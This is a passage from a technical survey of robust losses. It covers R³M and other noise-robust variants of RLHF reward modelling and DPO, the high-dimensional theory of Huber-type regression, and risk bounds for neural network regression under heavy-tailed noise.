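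The ℓ1 penalty always leaves a corrected sample with a residual of λ. She and Owen then switched to hard thresholding, which sets each correction to either zero or the whole residual, so a corrected sample has no influence on the fit. Hard thresholding gave the ten outliers corrections between 9.7 and 10.8 and all other cases zero, so the final fit was ordinary least squares on the 65 good cases. The corresponding loss is not convex, and most of their procedures start from a preliminary robust fit.

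### R³M: corrections for human preferences

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score responses in agreement with these choices. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong et al., 2024) applies ℓ1-penalised corrections to the reward model in a method called R³M.

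Let the margin m be the score of the response that the annotator picked minus the score of the other one. The usual Bradley–Terry model puts the probability of the annotator's choice at σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Training minimises −log σ(m), which is cross-entropy with two classes. R³M adds a correction δ to each margin and minimises

−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|.

Raising δ saves 1 − σ(m + δ) per unit and costs λ. A negative δ never helps, because it increases both parts. The best δ is therefore positive only if 1 − σ(m) exceeds λ, and it then grows until σ(m + δ) = 1 − λ. Solving for δ gives the update in the paper:

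δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0}.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin has size 1 − σ(m + δ), so it never exceeds λ. With λ = 0.2, log(1/λ − 1) is 1.386, and three example margins give:

| Margin | Pull under cross-entropy | Correction δ | Pull under R³M |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 4.386 | 0.200 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.386 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.119 |

With λ = 0.2, R³M corrects every pair whose label has a fitted probability below 80%, including pairs with a margin of 0, where the model gives both orderings equal probability. The penalty λ must be at least 0.5 for R³M to correct only pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels.

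The cap also limits the effect of a wrong label. Under cross-entropy, a pair pulls the margin m up with strength σ(−m), and the same pair with its label flipped pulls it down with strength σ(m). These strengths add up to 1, so flipping the label changes the pull by 1 whatever the margin. With λ = 0.2, the change is at most 0.4, and at a margin of 3 it is about 0.25.

During training, R³M computes each δ from the current margin and then takes a gradient step on the reward model. It does not need to store the corrections, and the step is the same as with a loss that has no corrections, which equals −log σ(m) for margins m above log(1/λ − 1) and is a straight line with slope −λ below that.

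### The price when annotators disagree

Capping the gradient from each comparison changes what the reward model estimates, even if every label is an honest judgement. Suppose that a share p of annotators, more than half, prefers response A to response B. With many comparisons of this pair, the fitted margin m settles where the gradients from the majority and minority labels cancel. Under cross-entropy, this happens when p σ(−m) = (1 − p) σ(m), so σ(m) = p, the true probability.

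With λ below 0.5, the minority's pull is at the cap, because the model contradicts those annotators. The balance becomes

p σ(−m) = (1 − p) λ, so σ(m) = 1 − λ(1 − p)/p.

For λ = 0.2, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.978 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.867. The order of the two responses is still right, but the margins are too large: 3.78 instead of 2.20 in the first case and 1.87 instead of 0.41 in the second. The distortion is worst for near-even splits, with 51 to 49 becoming 81 to 19.

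Inflated margins matter because the size of the reward determines how far training moves the language model. Standard RLHF balances the reward against a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from the original model. At the optimum, the odds of producing A rather than B are multiplied by e^(m/β), where m is the reward margin. For the 60–40 pair and β = 0.5, the correct factor is 2.25, while the inflated margin gives 42. A more robust reward model can therefore produce a more extreme language model, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help.

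The inflated margins are also inconsistent with each other. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. The Bradley–Terry model then implies that 69% prefer A to C. Fitted separately with λ = 0.2, the three margins would be 1.87, 1.87 and 2.33, but the first two must sum to the third. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best compromise is 1.5, 1.5 and 3.0, and the model predicts that 95% prefer A to C.

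A larger λ removes most of the problem. If λ is at least 0.5, the fitted probability is exact for every p between 0.5 and λ, and the formula above applies only when p is above λ. With λ = 0.75, p = 0.6 is fitted as 0.6 and p = 0.9 as 0.917. But a contradicted label then keeps up to three quarters of its maximum pull.

### What the theorem proves

Bukharin and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified setting with finitely many prompts and responses and a separate reward for each combination. Of n comparisons, s are corrupt, and both the rewards and the corruptions stay within fixed bounds. With λ = 1/n, the average squared error of the margins is, with high probability, at most

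(4/γ²) × (4s/n + C₀N/n),

where N is the number of prompt–response combinations, C₀ is a constant, and γ is a number below 1/4 that shrinks as the bounds get wider. Ordinary maximum likelihood on clean data has an error of order N/n. The paper concludes that R³M can be as accurate with corrupt labels as without them, as long as s is no larger than about N.

The theorem's choice of λ makes every correction zero at the minimum. In the objective it analyses, the log-likelihood is an average over n comparisons, while the penalty is a plain sum. Raising one correction from zero therefore lowers the negative log-likelihood by (1/n)(1 − σ(m + δ)) per unit, which is always less than 1/n, but raises the penalty by exactly 1/n per unit. With every correction at zero, the estimator is ordinary maximum likelihood with a bound on the rewards.

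The proof confirms this reading. It sets λ to 1/n because one of its lemmas shows that the slope of the likelihood with respect to any correction is at most 1/n. The training algorithm omits the factor 1/n, so this choice corresponds to λ = 1 there. As λ approaches 1, log(1/λ − 1) goes to minus infinity and the update returns zero for every pair.

The bound can still be correct, but it describes how well the standard method tolerates a few bounded corruptions, and it gives no reason to prefer R³M. It also doesn't support the paper's claim that R³M provably identifies outliers. The theorem bounds the average squared error of the corrections, but when few labels are corrupt, setting every correction to zero already makes that error small. The experiments used values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9, none of which the theorem covers. If a fixed 1% of labels is corrupt, the bound never falls below 2.56,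 regardless of the number of comparisons.

### Experiments with robots and Llama 2

In the robotics experiments, Bukharin and colleagues used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, whose true reward is known. They used the true reward to generate preference labels under three kinds of noise at three levels each, trained a reward model with R³M or plain cross-entropy, and then trained the robot on the learned reward with ten random seeds. R³M did better than cross-entropy in 26 of the 27 settings. The exception was HalfCheetah at the mildest level of one noise type, where 6.25% of the labels were corrupt.

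Three of these settings contain no added corruption. In the "stochastic" noise model, the probability of a label is σ(true reward difference / temperature), which at temperature 1 is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. At that temperature, R³M performed better on all three robots. Tuning selected λ = 0.7 for HalfCheetah, 0.5 for Ant and 0.8 for Hopper, all in the range where margins are nearly undistorted. At temperatures 2 and 3 it selected lower values, between 0.1 and 0.5.

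The gains under stochastic noise are hard to attribute to outlier removal. A higher temperature only divides all rewards by 2 or 3, so the labels still follow a Bradley–Terry model and cross-entropy is still the correct likelihood. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, since R³M was tuned over nine values of λ in addition to the settings that both methods shared. The other noise types are better tests of robustness. In one, simulated annotators gave too much weight to the last moments of each clip.

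For language models, Bukharin and colleagues combined the corrections with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Its margin is β times the difference between two log-ratios, one for each response, that compare the response's probability under the new model with that under the original. They trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on public datasets of dialogues and of summaries, and Claude 3 Sonnet compared the results with the original model's responses on 800 prompts per task. Without any added corruption, the win rates were:

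| Method | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO with dropout | 61.9% | 53.9% |
| SLiC-HF, another preference loss | 62.3% | 58.4% |
| DPO after filtering out suspect pairs | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| DPO with R³M | 64.1% | 62.1% |

With 800 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. R³M's gains over DPO, 4.3 and 4.4 points, are a little under two standard errors of the difference if the two rates are treated as independent. The similar gains on both tasks strengthen the evidence, but it is still moderate at best. When Bukharin and colleagues flipped 10% or 20% of the labels at random, R³M still beat DPO on both tasks, by a larger margin on summaries.

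R³M gave a nonzero correction to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs, and Claude 3 agreed with the human labels less often on those pairs than on the rest. Some of the corrected pairs are probably mislabelled, although close calls on which annotators differ would produce much the same result. For the summaries, the candidate values of λ were 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, so the correction reduced a pair's influence on the gradient by at most 35%. These runs can't measure how much the method hurts performance on clean data, because nobody knows how many of the original labels are wrong.

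### Two places to clip cross-entropy

The loss that remains after minimising out R³M's corrections had already appeared in *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020). They call it the Huberised logistic loss and derive it by clipping the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the score. Their results on this loss therefore apply to R³M. On clean data, minimising it still leads to the right classification, and scores keep a one-to-one relation with probabilities if the cap on the derivative is at least 0.5. With a smaller cap that relation is lost, which matches the jump from an even split to a fitted probability of 80% at λ = 0.2.

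Their main result on this loss is that, for any cap, there is a linearly separable dataset on which adding symmetric label noise makes the linear classifier that minimises the Huberised loss no better than guessing. A linear reward model is also a linear classifier, whose input is the difference between two responses' features.

Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021) rebuilt such a dataset when they reproduced the paper's experiments. A quarter of the points lie far from the boundary, and half lie close to it. A far point with a flipped label produces a large loss if the classifier puts much weight on the first coordinate, so training keeps that weight small. Another group of points then tilts the boundary until all the close points fall on the wrong side. With 20% of the labels flipped, classifiers trained with cross-entropy and with its Huberised version each classified 50% of the test points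 correctly. Menon and colleagues point out that this is a worst case, and that the harm is often smaller with real data and nonlinear models.

Their remedy is to clip the derivative with respect to the probability p of the labelled class. The resulting loss is partly linear in p:

- −log p, if p is above 1/τ;
- −τp + log τ + 1, if p is at most 1/τ.

For two classes, the gradient with respect to the score in the linear part has magnitude τp(1 − p), which goes to zero as p, the probability the model gives to the label, goes to zero. For the cat picture mislabelled as a dog, with a label probability of 0.0001, the partly linear loss with τ = 10 reduces this magnitude from almost 1 to 0.001. In the experiment with 20% flipped labels, the model trained with this loss classified every test point correctly. Menon and colleagues also prove that symmetric noise does limited damage, in that the best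 model for clean data is at most a fixed amount worse than the optimum on the noisy data.

The same mechanism can slow down learning from clean data, because an untrained network also gives correct labels low probabilities. With 100 classes, the labelled class starts at a probability of about 0.01. Every sample is then in the linear part of the loss, where its gradient is a tenth of its usual size for τ = 10 and half for τ = 50. This fits Mizrahi and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. With clean labels, τ = 10 lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 60.6%, while τ = 50 did not lower it.

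### Dropping the least likely samples

Trimmed likelihood goes further and leaves suspect samples out. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) jointly choose the reward model and a share 1 − ε of the comparisons to maximise the likelihood of the comparisons they keep. Their algorithm alternates between keeping the comparisons most likely under the current model and refitting the model to them, and stops when the likelihood barely improves.

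In this setting, an attacker can inspect the data and then change a fraction ε of the comparisons in any way, including the features of the responses. Alternation alone fails if the features are corrupt, so the method first filters out comparisons with outlying features. For linear models and data that cover all relevant situations, the final policy falls short of the best one by an amount nearly proportional to ε. With weaker assumptions about coverage, the shortfall grows as the square root or the fourth root of ε. Unlike the R³M theorem, these results concern an estimator that differs from ordinary maximum likelihood.

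Trimming clean data inflates margins too, because the least likely comparisons are the minority votes. If 90% of annotators prefer A and the method drops 5% of the comparisons, the remaining votes split 90 to 5, and the fitted probability is 0.947. If it drops 10%, no minority votes are left and the margin grows without limit. This can happen when someone overestimates the error rate.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses a different trimming rule, which removes the K pairs whose flips could change the gradient most, without trying to identify which labels an attacker flipped. The error bound has one term for flipped pairs that remain after trimming and another for the bias from discarding good data. Raising K can reduce the first term but increase the second.

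### Losses that let contradicted preferences fade

The ordinary preference loss already limits a pair's pull on the margin to 1. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, argue that the pull of a flipped label should also fall to zero as the model becomes confident that the label is wrong, as it does with Tukey's biweight. They prove that DPO and four well-known variants lack this property. Their loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies a pair's pull by the probability the model gives its label, raised to the power γ. With γ = 1, a pair at a margin of −3 pulls with a strength of 0.045 instead of 0.953. The analysis assumes that the correct model gives flipped labels a probability close to zero. That is reasonable for obvious mistakes but not when the two responses are close in quality, where a flipped label may still have a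 probability of 40%.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is a constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss ℓ(m) = σ(−m), with K = 1. If a share e of the labels is flipped at random, the expected loss becomes

(1 − e) ℓ(m) + e ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2e) ℓ(m) + eK.

Label noise below 50% only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the best reward model stays the same with unlimited data. The paper shows that this also holds if annotators make mistakes more often in one direction, because swapping the two responses in a pair reverses its label.

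However, such a loss carries no information about how strong a preference is. For a 60–40 split in preferences, the same calculation gives a loss of 0.2 ℓ(m) plus a constant, and this loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward that ranks responses correctly is enough to improve on the original language model. Improving on that model is a weaker goal than finding the best balance between reward and drift, which depends on the margins.

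Two other variants of DPO start from an assumed rate c of wrong labels. As *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes them, cDPO softens each label according to c, and rDPO reweights the loss to cancel the average effect of the errors. If the data are in fact clean, both distort the result, in opposite directions. The table compares the fitted probabilities for a single pair with unlimited clean comparisons:

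| Loss | Pull at margin −3 | True 0.6 becomes | True 0.9 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, as in DPO | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| R³M, λ = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| R³M, λ = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| cDPO, c = 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| rDPO, c = 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A low pull at −3 tends to come with inflated margins, but rDPO has inflated margins even though its pull is higher than cross-entropy's. It corrects for the average effect of wrong labels but doesn't limit the effect of any single wrong label.

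DPO-PRO, the method in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), optimises for the worst case within a range of possible preference probabilities. This amounts to penalising overconfidence where the preference signal is weak, whereas R³M with a small λ inflates margins most in those cases.

*Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) limits how far the language model moves rather than the size of the gradient at each step. It makes several passes over the same batch of comparisons and sets a pair's gradient to zero once the model has moved too far from its state at the start of the batch. This helps keep small gradients from adding up over many steps.

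## Theory for models with many parameters

The efficiency figures for estimating a single value carry over to linear regression only when samples far outnumber coefficients. Crystallographers had a rule of thumb of at least five samples per parameter, which Huber repeated in lectures in 1972. In 2013 El Karoui, Bean, Bickel, Lim and Yu analyzed the case where the number of parameters p is a fixed share of the number of samples n. Yu (2013), in *Stability*, reports their finding that under Laplace (double-exponential) noise, squared error gives a more accurate estimate than absolute error once p/n exceeds about 0.3. This happens even though absolute error is the maximum-likelihood loss and, when parameters are few, needs only half as many samples as squared error for the same accuracy.

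### Estimation error as extra noise

Suppose that the inputs are independent normal variables with variance 1. Leave one sample out, fit the model to the others, and predict the missing target. The prediction misses by

u = w + sZ,

where w is the noise in that sample, Z is a standard normal variable and s² is the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. Each coefficient's error may be tiny, but there are p of them, each multiplied by a random input, and their sum is normally distributed. *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* describes this term as noise that "leaks" from the other estimated parameters.

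The loss therefore acts on u rather than w. If w is Laplace noise, the added normal noise rounds off the sharp peak of its distribution. At p/n = 0.5, the extra noise under squared error has as much variance as the original noise. Yu explains the switch at 0.3 by arguing that u still behaves much like Laplace noise below that ratio and more like normal noise above it.

### The pair of equations

When the left-out sample joins the fit, it pulls the prediction towards its own target. Its residual shrinks from u to a smaller value r, which satisfies

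r + cψ(r) = u.

Here ψ is the derivative of the loss, and the constant c measures how easily the model gives way. Two equations determine c and s:

- average of dr/du = 1 − p/n
- average of (u − r)² = (p/n) × s²

The upper equation relates the model's flexibility to the number of parameters per sample. The lower one relates how strongly the samples pull on the estimate to the estimation error they cause.

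For squared error, r = u/(1 + c), and the equations give s² = σ²p/(n − p), where σ² is the noise variance. For absolute error, r is zero whenever u is at most c in size, so the upper equation means that the model fits a share p/n of the samples exactly. Bickel (2012), in *Robustness and High Dimensional Data*, gives a closed formula for absolute error under normal noise. Laplace noise requires a numerical solution. The table shows s² under absolute error divided by s² under squared error:

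| p/n | Normal noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 1.52 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 1.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.31 |

In Bickel's simulations with 1,000 samples, fits that minimized absolute error had an average error within 2.5% of the prediction. Yu reports that the switch also occurs near 0.3 when the inputs come from a brain-imaging experiment and the noise is simulated Laplace noise.

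These ratios no longer show how many extra samples a loss needs, because s² is not proportional to 1/n. With 500 parameters, 1,000 samples and normal noise, minimizing absolute error gives 1.49 times the error of minimizing squared error. Squared error would give that same larger error with about 837 samples, so absolute error needs about 20% more data, compared with 57% when there are few parameters.

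The Huber loss's disadvantage on clean data also shrinks as p/n grows. With k = 1.345 and noise of variance 1, its s² is 5% above that of squared error when parameters are few, but only about 2% above it at p/n = 0.5. This happens because a flexible model fits part of the noise. At p/n = 0.5, the training residuals under squared error have a standard deviation of 0.71 rather than 1, so fewer of them reach the threshold. A noise level estimated from the residuals is also too low. Lei, Bickel and El Karoui (2016), in *Asymptotics For High Dimensional Regression M-Estimates*, warn that residuals in this setting don't accurately reflect the noise, and that the usual bootstrap methods for computing standard errors fail too.

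Although the theory describes an infinite limit, it can be useful for small datasets. Lei and colleagues simulated Huber regression with 50 samples and compared two approximations to the distribution of an estimated coefficient, one from classical theory and one that holds p/n, the ratio of parameters to samples, fixed. The fixed-ratio approximation was more accurate at every ratio from 0.1 to 0.9 when the noise was normal or moderately heavy-tailed. Under Cauchy noise, the classical approximation was more accurate at low ratios.

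### The best loss for a given p/n

The two equations combine into a familiar form. Writing g(u) for u − r, the part of the left-out residual that the fit absorbs,

s² = (p/n) × E[g²] / (E[g′])².

This is the classical variance formula with g in place of ψ and u in place of the noise. The same lower limit applies, so s² is at least (p/n)/I, where I is now the Fisher information of u. *High-dimensional regression* (Bean, 2013) presents a loss that reaches this limit when the logarithm of the noise density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace noise.

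Under this loss, the training residual is

r = u + s² × (log f)′(u),

where f is the density of u. The right-hand side equals the average value of the noise w among samples with left-out residual u. The optimal loss therefore leaves each sample with a residual equal to the best guess of its noise, and the model fits the rest. Advani and Ganguli, in *An equivalence between high dimensional Bayes optimal inference and M-estimation*, derive the same losses from Bayesian inference.

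For normal noise, u is normal too, and squared error is optimal at every p/n. For Laplace noise, the optimal loss is close to absolute error when p/n is small. As p/n grows, the loss becomes curved around zero while its tails stay nearly straight, so it resembles a Huber loss with a rising threshold. At p/n = 0.5, Bean's slides give s as about 1.35 for noise of variance 2, so s² is about 9% lower than under squared error and 22% lower than under absolute error. With few parameters, the reduction relative to squared error would be 50%.

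Building this loss requires knowing the noise distribution. Bellec and Koriyama, in *Error estimation and adaptive tuning for unregularized robust M-estimator*, instead choose the Huber threshold from the data. They estimate the error as

s² ≈ p × (sum of ψ(r)² over all samples) / (N − p)²,

where N is the number of samples with residuals inside the threshold. One computes this for a range of thresholds and keeps the one with the smallest estimate. They prove that the choice is asymptotically the best in the range, even for noise so heavy-tailed that it has no finite mean, although the proof needs the noise to have a smooth component. The denominator also shows a risk of low thresholds: if N is barely larger than p, the error becomes very large.

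### When the variance becomes infinite

For a single value, Huber's estimator with a suitable threshold has a finite worst-case variance at any level of symmetric contamination below 100%. *Variance Breakdown* shows that this guarantee fails in regression with many parameters, because estimation error feeds on itself. If V is the worst-case variance for a single value and the clean noise has variance 1, the extra noise satisfies

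s² = (p/n) × V × (1 + s²).

When V × p/n is below 1, the solution is finite. Otherwise each round of estimation error produces at least as much again, and no finite s satisfies the equation. With the best threshold, V is 1/I, where I is the smallest Fisher information that the contamination can bring about. The worst-case variance of a coefficient, multiplied by n, is then 1/(I − p/n), and becomes infinite once I is no larger than p/n. The formula gives:

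| Samples per parameter | Clean data | 5% bad | 10% bad | Variance infinite from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very many | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.49 | never |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.44 | 1.75 | 61% bad |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.68 | 2.12 | 46% bad |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.38 | 5.84 | 19% bad |

The theory supports the crystallographers' rule. With five samples per parameter, 10% contamination raises the worst-case variance by 70%, compared with 49% when estimating a single value. With two samples per parameter, the same contamination nearly triples the variance.

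The paper also reports a simulation with 500 samples and 250 parameters. With 5% bad samples, the standard error stayed near 1.9 whether the bad noise values were ±5 or ±100. With 18.75%, just below the critical 19.24%, it grew from 3.5 at ±5 to 37.9 at ±100, although the formula's maximum at that level is 11.7. The discrepancy is probably due to chance variation in the number of bad samples, which averages 94 but exceeds the critical 96 in many datasets.

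### What a penalty on the weights adds

The estimators so far minimise the loss alone. Network training usually also includes weight decay, which in a linear model amounts to a ridge penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared coefficients. Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data*, calculate the effect of this penalty when the noise, the inputs or both have heavy tails. They compare each estimator with the Bayes-optimal one, which is built with full knowledge of the distributions involved. Their derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, but the results agree well with simulations with 1,000 parameters.

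When the noise had infinite variance, tuning only the Huber threshold and keeping a small fixed penalty left the error clearly above the Bayes-optimal level. Tuning the penalty as well brought the error to that level or very close to it. Squared error with the best penalty was enough for normal noise but not for heavy-tailed noise, even when the variance was finite. The results were similar when the inputs were contaminated. Absolute error did about as well as the other losses or worse.

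Much of the penalty's benefit is unrelated to outliers. With normal noise, two samples per parameter and a signal as strong as the noise, squared error has s² = 1 without a penalty and 0.41 with the best ridge penalty. At the same ratio of samples to parameters, replacing squared error with absolute error changes s² by a factor of 1.49, so shrinking the coefficients matters more on clean data than the choice of loss.

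A badly chosen penalty can also distort the choice of threshold. Adomaityte and colleagues found that, with a small fixed penalty, the best threshold k was close to zero when samples were scarce and jumped to an ordinary size as the number of samples grew. *Asymptotic Characterisation of Robust Empirical Risk Minimisation Performance* (2023) notes that a Huber loss with a tiny k is almost k times the absolute error. Lowering k then weakens the loss relative to the penalty, so a tiny threshold probably compensates for a penalty that is too small.

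### More parameters than samples

Large networks often have more weights than training samples and can fit every target exactly. All residuals are then zero, and squared error, absolute error and Huber loss all reach their minimum of zero. The three losses therefore have the same minimisers, which fit the bad targets as exactly as the good ones. The ℓ1-penalised corrections don't help, because with no residuals to absorb, every correction is zero.

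If a linear model's weights start at zero and its training inputs are linearly independent, gradient descent that reaches an exact fit arrives at the same weights under all three losses, even if the routes differ. Each gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights, and the loss affects only the coefficients. The weights therefore remain a linear combination of the inputs, and only one such combination fits every target. In a network, the gradients ∇f(x) change during training, so different losses can lead to different exact fits, but this is no reason to prefer the one from a robust loss.

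The choice of loss matters again when training stops early. In an extreme case, a model has a separate weight for each sample, and no sample affects another's prediction. All predictions start at 0, the clean targets are 1, and one bad target is 100. Training takes small steps, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. By time 3, training with squared error has covered 95% of the distance to every target, so the prediction for the bad sample is 95. With Huber loss (k = 1), the clean predictions have also covered 95% of the distance, but the bad sample's prediction has reached only 3. It takes until time 102 for Huber loss to fit the bad target almost as closely as the clean ones. Stopping therefore gives a good model over a long period of training with the robust loss, but at no point with squared error.

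Strong enough weight decay can make the protection permanent. With λ = 0.1 in the same example, the final prediction for the bad sample is 91 under squared error and 10 under Huber loss, while the clean predictions are 0.91 under both. The limit of 10 is k/λ, the prediction at which the penalty's gradient equals in size the largest gradient the bad sample can produce. With λ = 0.01, this limit is 100, and the final prediction for the bad sample is 99 under both losses.

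*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) gives another reason to avoid exact fits. It proves that estimators that fit their training data too closely can't reach the best possible rate of convergence when an adversary perturbs the inputs at prediction time. Its numerical results suggest stopping gradient descent considerably earlier than the point that minimizes ordinary test error. Perturbed inputs are a different problem from bad training targets, so these results support early stopping for bad targets only indirectly.

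### Linearity and random inputs

One can't simply insert a network's number of weights into these equations, because they assume that each input affects the prediction through a fixed set of coefficients, whereas a network learns its own features. Many different sets of weights can also produce the same predictions, so the number of weights is a poor measure of how closely a network can follow the data.

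The assumption of random normal inputs is also restrictive. With many such inputs, all samples have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the theory does not cover samples with extreme inputs. The theory also assumes that each prediction combines many small coefficient errors. This fails in a design that Lei and colleagues point to, where each group of samples has its own coefficient. With three samples per group, absolute error estimates each coefficient by a median of three values and squared error by a mean of three. Under Laplace noise, the median has 4% less variance than the mean. With random normal inputs and the same p/n of one third, squared error would do slightly better.

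Adomaityte and colleagues relaxed the assumption of normally distributed inputs by letting the overall size of the inputs vary from sample to sample. They tested the resulting heavy-tailed theory on the daily returns of 858 stocks, with simulated targets. For ridge regression with squared error, it predicted the error much better than the theory based on normal inputs.

*Precise Asymptotics for Dense High-Dimensional Huber Regression under Heteroscedasticity* (Zhou, Venkataramanan and Zou, 2026) allows the noise level to depend on the inputs and also covers many non-normal inputs, such as uniform ones. It shows that when the noise is skewed, Huber estimates can settle around the wrong coefficients, while squared-error estimates remain centred on the right ones. The gap between Huber's estimate and the mean grows with the noise level, so an input that affects only the noise level seems to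 affect the target. In a simulation with 4,000 samples and 500 parameters, the estimate of a coefficient whose true value was zero was visibly displaced from zero. Symmetric noise does not cause this shift.

Random-feature models are closer to neural networks because they pass the inputs through a fixed random layer and train only the weights after it. *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* (2026) studies them under heavy-tailed noise but leaves out robust losses, partly because these have no closed-form solution and require a lot of computation in this setting. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) drops linearity and proves that deep networks trained with Huber loss are robust to heavy-tailed noise for every threshold. Its results are upper bounds on the error rather than exact values, so they can't show at what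 network size one loss starts to outperform another.

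## Error bounds for neural network regression

Exact error formulas like those for linear regression are unavailable for networks that learn their own features, so researchers prove bounds instead. An upper bound guarantees that the error is at most a certain size, and a lower bound shows that no better guarantee exists. Most bounds give the rate of convergence but not the relative efficiency.

### One bound for all Lipschitz losses

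*Risk Bounds for Robust Deep Learning* covers regression networks trained with any Lipschitz loss, including non-convex ones such as Tukey's biweight. It assumes that the samples are independent draws from one distribution and that the inputs and the noise have finite second moments. It also caps the weights: the squared weights of each layer may add up to at most b². For a network with l hidden layers, the average loss on new data then exceeds that of the best network in the class by at most a constant times

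c × (b^(l+1) × (l + 1) × s_x + s_y) / (t√n),

with probability at least 1 − t. Here c is the steepest slope of the loss, which is k for Huber loss and 1 for absolute error. The root-mean-square length of the inputs is s_x, and the root-mean-square size of the noise is s_y. The width of the network does not enter the bound. The depth enters exponentially if b is above 1.

The proof studies the gap between a network's average loss on the training data and its average loss on new data. If this gap is small for every network in the class at once, the network with the lowest training loss can't be much worse than the best one on new data. The argument has three steps:

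1. The average size of the largest gap is at most twice the largest correlation that any network's losses have with random signs, +1 or −1, attached to the samples.
2. Because the loss is Lipschitz, one can replace the losses by the residuals at the price of a factor proportional to c. What remains depends on how well the networks can match random signs, and a known result limits this for networks with bounded weights.
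3. A concentration inequality for heavy-tailed data shows that the largest gap rarely lies far above its average.

The third step requires the losses to have finite variance. Finite second moments of the data are enough for a Lipschitz loss, whereas squared error would require finite fourth moments.

In the abstract, "efficient" describes the resulting predictions and refers to the 1/√n rate. Known bounds for squared error and for bounded losses depend on n and on the network's dimensions in a similar way. The bound can't measure relative efficiency. Huber loss with k = 1 and absolute error both have c = 1 and so have the same bound, although their efficiencies for estimating a single value with normal noise are 90% and 64%.

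The bound also applies to the excess robust loss, not to the distance from the true function. Near the true function, the Huber loss grows roughly with the square of the prediction error, so an excess loss of order n^(−1/2) corresponds to a prediction error of order n^(−1/4). The constants are very large, and the paper includes no attempt to reduce them. For two hidden layers with b, c, s_x and s_y all equal to 1, the proof guarantees an excess loss of at most 0.1 with 90% probability only when there are at least about 320 billion samples.

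The guarantee deteriorates in proportion to the noise term s_y, which is a weakness in a theory of robustness. If 1% of the targets are off by 1,000, s_y is about 100, and if they are off by a million, it is about 100,000, although the gradient of a Huber loss on those targets is the same size in both cases. The proof could probably avoid this by bounding the difference between two networks' losses on the same sample, instead of bounding each network's loss separately. That difference is at most c times the difference between their predictions, however large the noise.

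### The claim about corrupted inputs

*Risk Bounds* also applies its theorem to corrupted inputs. In its example, each input value comes from a corrupting distribution with some probability and from a normal distribution otherwise. The rate stays the same as long as the share of corrupted values times their mean square does not exceed the variance of the clean values. For corruption of moderate size, the paper concludes that the theorem "ensures effective learning whatever the fraction of corrupted data is".

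This seems to conflict with the classical result that a bad input can do unlimited damage under a robust loss. The example avoids the conflict by assuming that the noise is small relative to the best network's prediction from the corrupted input, so the targets still fit the inputs as recorded. That assumption suits heavy-tailed inputs but not recording errors, because the target then matches the true input rather than the recorded one.

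A model with one weight, f(x) = wx, shows the difference. Suppose the target always equals the true input, so the correct weight is 1, and 1% of the inputs are recorded at 1,000 times their true value. Minimising absolute error gives w = 0.001, because changing the weight affects the total error on the wrongly recorded inputs about ten times as much as on the correct ones (0.01 × 1,000 = 10). The theorem still holds, since a weight of 0.001 predicts the corrupted data better than any other weight, but that weight is useless for correctly recorded inputs.

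Smaller errors do less harm. With a factor of 10, about the limit of the paper's condition at 1% corruption, absolute error still gives w = 1, while squared error gives 0.55. The robust loss helps here, but the theorem does not prove this, because its guarantee covers only predictions for data with the same corruption.

### Three sources of error under heavy-tailed noise

Fan and colleagues measure the root-mean-square distance between the fitted network and the true mean function, which is usually what a user of regression wants to know. An earlier bound for heavy-tailed noise, by Shen and colleagues (2021), was too loose to show any benefit from a robust loss.

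They assume that the noise has mean zero for every input and p finite moments, where p now stands for the order of the moment and not the number of parameters. This means that the average of |noise|^p is finite, with p at least 2. The true function and the network's outputs stay between −M and M. Let S be the square of the network's width times its depth, which measures its complexity, and let m = n/S be the number of samples per unit of complexity. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error is the largest of three terms:

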